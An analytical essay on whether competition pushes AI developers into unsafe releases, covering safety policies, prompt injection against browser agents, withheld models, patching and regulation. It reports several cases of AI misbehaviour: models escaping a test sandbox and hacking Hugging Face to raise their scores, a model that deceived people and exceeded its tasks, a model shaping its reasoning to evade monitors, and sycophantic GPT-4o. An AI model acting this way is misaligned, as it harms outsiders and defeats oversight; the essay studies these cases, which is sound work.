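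Developers have also released models without first publishing a report on their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Google said it had considered the release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, but customers who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in those three weeks had to trust that it was safe.

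The clearest case of selling a product with a known weakness is the AI agent, which does tasks for the user such as reading e-mail and filling in web forms. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides text in a web page that instructs the agent to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The agent may obey because it can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads.

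When Anthropic began testing an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported that prompt injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. At the lower rate, a user who met ten independent attacks would have about a 70% chance of at least one succeeding. Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers and blocked the agent from some risky kinds of website. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that prompt injection was still an unsolved problem, and the company offered a mode in which the agent could not use the customer's logged-in accounts.

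Both companies were open about the weakness, unlike the camera makers with their factory passwords. Nobody knew how to remove it, so waiting a few months would not have helped. The companies had to decide whether to sell a useful product with a permanent weakness or not sell it at all, which is a different decision from whether to skip the last few weeks of testing.

### What the companies' policies say about rivals

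Large AI developers have written policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature many of these policies share. Two of these policies explicitly make safety depend on what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

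OpenAI reasons that a careless rival limits how much good its own safeguards can do. A criminal who can get help with a weapon from one model gains little from a second. This makes sense for one company, but small increases in risk from several companies can add up. Suppose a careless release leads to 100 attacks a year, and five other developers each relax their safeguards, causing four more apiece. Each could truthfully call its own increase small, but together they would cause 20 more attacks a year.

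The requirement to announce the change constrains OpenAI, because it lets outsiders see when the company has used the clause. However, the framework also has OpenAI's internal safety group consider the risk that other companies' models already pose in its ordinary reviews of whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not have to announce when it uses this provision, and the company's leaders, not the safety group, make the final decision.

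Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that it would handle persuasion through its other rules.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says in the policy that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its first policy, from 2023, had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes that earlier requirement as a commitment to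 stop both development and deployment until adequate protections were ready.

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to *Business Insider* quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

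Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its close competitors have such an argument, it will hold back until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race models predict the worst cuts in safety. The first promise also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

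Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible for any one company, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that protection against the most capable states' hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had put an earlier set of protections in place on its own in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost.

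Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that such promises are worthless. But Anthropic also added new duties, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, outside review of that report. In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Any company has that freedom, and it gives customers and rivals much less to rely on than a promise did.

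These policies are good evidence that developers consider their rivals when deciding how much safety to require, but weaker evidence that rivalry has already made a product less safe. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". A company that wants to move fast for its own reasons also has an incentive to blame its competitors.

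### Models that companies held back

Developers have also delayed, restricted or cancelled products, sometimes at considerable cost.

| Date | Product | What the company did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | ChatGPT "adult mode" | OpenAI postponed it indefinitely | Age checks made too many errors, and advisers feared harm to mental health |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | The model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws |
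| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed its release and restricted its strongest hacking abilities | It might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release | It deceived people and went beyond its assigned tasks |

OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode for business reasons as much as for safety. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributes the decision partly to investors and to a change in strategy. Restricting Mythos Preview protected the public more directly, since it gave the maintainers of important software time to repair it. The restriction also left Anthropic with a product that companies were eager to try, so it may have cost Anthropic less than it seems.

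OpenAI delayed Astra after an accident in July 2026, when two of its models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) identified them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. A later Fortune report (2026) adds that they then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to score higher on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

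OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it would slow the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported.

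The pause was fairly short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved for trusted testers.

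The extra work seems to have improved the model. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests that testers disguised to get past its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the July accident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials when its usual protections were switched off, and Astra never did. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had also become better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which people use to monitor it, and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI released the model and disclosed the problem.

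OpenAI took a stronger step when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). The company gave up a release that customers would probably have wanted, because of a fault that many of them might not have noticed at first.

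The cancellation may still have cost OpenAI little. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a new product to sell. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI therefore had little to lose by delaying a product that would attract more customers than it could serve. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

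In the same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Without knowing how many days the requirements add, customers can't tell a safety delay from an ordinary engineering delay.

Race models that leave no room for restraint do not easily explain these decisions. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down even though both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But it did so after a public accident, as Microsoft did after the worms of 2001 and Google after the break-in of 2009, so the episode is better evidence of how embarrassment affects companies than of how cautious they are before anything has gone wrong.

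Governments can also restrict a release, and such cases shouldn't count as voluntary restraint. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an order from the Trump administration to cut off foreign nationals, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the government that its reviews of new models were "not our preferred long term model".

### Repairing a model already in use

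Developers run most of their leading models on their own computers, so they can replace a bad version for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, began to withdraw it on the 28th and finished about a day later. By comparison, even Chrome's automatic patches took many months to reach the last vulnerable computers.

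OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and users in trials had liked the new version. It released the update because of those trials and later called that decision wrong. More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped, because flattery improved the model's score on the main measure of quality, which was whether users were pleased.

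Replacing a model quickly also depends on users accepting the change. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, so many customers objected that it soon restored the old model for paying users. People can become attached to the behaviour that a developer wants to change, whereas Windows users seldom mind when a patch removes a vulnerability.

Repair is also less certain for AI models than for ordinary software. A patch usually removes a particular flaw completely, whereas retraining a model makes bad behaviour rarer. In OpenAI's test, even Astra complied with 8.5% of the disguised hacking requests before other safeguards could block them. Hosting a model removes the delay in delivering a repair, which was the slowest part for software, but a complete repair is harder to produce.

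Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a safer version. Users can also remove the safety training. *BadLlama* describes how researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. Condition 4 fails for these models much as it did for cameras that never received a patch, except that some owners may remove the protections on purpose.

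OpenAI seems to have taken this into account. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's first downloadable language model in years, explaining that nobody could recall the weights once they were out. OpenAI released the model in August, after testing how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it to do harm. The company was competing as hard that summer as in April, when the reports of hurried tests of o3 came out. One comparison can't prove much, but this one fits condition 4, since a developer that can't repair a product later has more reason to test it first.

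### Does early release teach developers about safety?

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually makes them safer, because developers learn from how people use them. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made a version of this argument in May 2024, after the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned and complained that products were taking priority over safety. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* quotes them as saying there is "no proven playbook" and that "empirical understanding" can help. Microsoft had defended Bing in the same way.

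Public release can reveal faults that testing misses. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public holds a billion conversations a day, it will occur about 100 times on the first day, and somebody will probably report it. Users recognised within days, for example, that a version of GPT-4o was too flattering, a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed.

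The 100 bad replies a day in this calculation would reveal a fault with little harm if they were insults, but if they were working recipes for a biological weapon, the first might already be a disaster, and the person who received it would not report it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour "before being fully mitigated".

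Withdrawing or improving a model after release can come too late for a person it has harmed. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety tests to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Developers learn most from early release about faults that are common, visible and reversible. They learn little about the catastrophes in the race models, because the first one may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Staged releases limit the harm done while developers learn. Anthropic's 1,000 browser users and Astra's first testers could find problems before they affected millions of people. But a model can behave well for a small group of trusted testers and still help a criminal who gets access a month later.

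OpenAI learned a different kind of lesson from the Hugging Face accident, in which an internal test harmed outsiders who had never signed up for the product. A longer delay before release would not have protected them, because one of the models involved had not been released.

### Outside pressure

Some companies now ask for rules that would slow both them and their competitors. In an essay on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers could not keep going "at maximum speed for much longer" and wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory. But according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown*, he gave no threshold at which a pause would start. Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals that month. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signers of a July letter on the pace of AI wanted the option to slow down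 later rather than a pause now.

OpenAI gave its reason in November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which welcomed competition as a source of progress but proposed limits that all developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. This agrees with the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms benefit from a rule that binds them all. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

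Critics have mostly targeted individual companies. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change of policy. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers want AI development to speed up and others want it to slow down, so they probably didn't agree on what a safe company would do. The statement is better evidence that breaking a promise does some damage to a company's reputation, at a time when it wants investors' money, than of a shared view of safety.

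The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they know the standards. The companies also choose their own auditors, the arrangement that Anderson blamed for lenient evaluations under the Common Criteria.

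California and the EU have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, as TensorFeed reports. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets both laws.

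The California law requires companies to follow safety plans that they write themselves, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. It sets no safety standard for models, but a large developer can no longer legally publish its safety report weeks after a major release, as Google did in 2025.

The two laws differ most in their penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The EU can fine such a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. As with the British device law, the effect depends on how likely companies think they are to be fined, and neither law has been in force long enough for its effect to be known.

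### The five conditions applied to AI

An early release has sometimes won lasting customers (condition 1). ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, months before Google's Bard, and by October 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users. But Microsoft gained very little from the risks it took in launching its Bing chatbot. Bing's share of the search market was 3.4% at the end of 2023, less than one percentage point higher than before Microsoft added the chatbot, according to StatCounter figures reported by *Bloomberg*.

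Switching AI models is also easier than switching away from Windows was. A business can often move to a rival's model by changing a few lines of code, and a new model may be out of date within weeks. Lock-in could grow as assistants store more of their users' history and companies build agents around one supplier. For now, a developer that releases a month late probably loses a month's advantage more often than it loses the market, although its managers may well believe otherwise.

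Customers find it hard to judge safety (condition 2). Most published numbers come from developers' own tests. Anthropic's 11.2% and OpenAI's 91.5% measure different things on different sets of attacks, so a buyer can't use them to choose between the companies. The GPT-4o trials were worse than a market for lemons, because users could compare the versions directly and still preferred the faulty one. Business customers have more reason to care about safety, as in Tsoy's model, because an agent that leaks their data harms them as well as strangers.

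Condition 3 holds for some kinds of harm and not for others. The July accident damaged Hugging Face and four other services, none of which had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. But investors can punish a visible mistake heavily. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, Reuters reported. The error harmed almost nobody. Investors probably feared that Google was losing the AI race. If so, the fall gave Google a reason to hurry as well as to check its facts.

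Repair (condition 4) works well enough for hosted models when the fault is visible and the damage is small, but it works badly for downloadable weights, prompt injection and any harm that is over before anyone notices. Developers are more tempted to release a hosted model early if they can replace it quickly, as *Sell First, Fix Later* predicts for software, but releasing early is dangerous when nobody can repair the faults.

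The effect of competition (condition 5) is the hardest to establish. Developers say, including in the two policies, that rivals limit what they can do alone. But competition was intense throughout 2026, and OpenAI hurried out several models and cancelled one that year. A fair test would compare a company's launches when a rival was about to release a similar model with its launches when none was, counting the serious faults in each model on the first day. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

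### Leaks and company statements as a sample

Most of the evidence of haste comes from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a journalist. Employees who thought a test had been long enough had nothing to report. Suppose a company releases 30 models in three years and its staff complain to the press about three of them. The number of rushed releases could be three, if every complaint was fair and no other release was rushed, or 20, if most employees kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs or valuable shares.

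Cancelled releases are even harder to count, because a company can drop a model it never announced without anyone outside knowing. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The public record may therefore omit many cases in which companies were cautious, as well as many in which they rushed.

Company statements are most believable when they are embarrassing. OpenAI gained little by admitting that it had ignored its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, or that its models had broken into another company. Anthropic could have kept quiet about how often attacks on its browser agent succeeded. But an admission can also promote a product. Saying that a model is too good at hacking for general release implies that it is very capable, and a company about to sell its shares may want investors to hear that.

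The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire could improve this evidence with little extra work. For every model, including cancelled ones, they could record how many days passed between the final version and the planned release, which tests the model failed, and who decided whether to release it.
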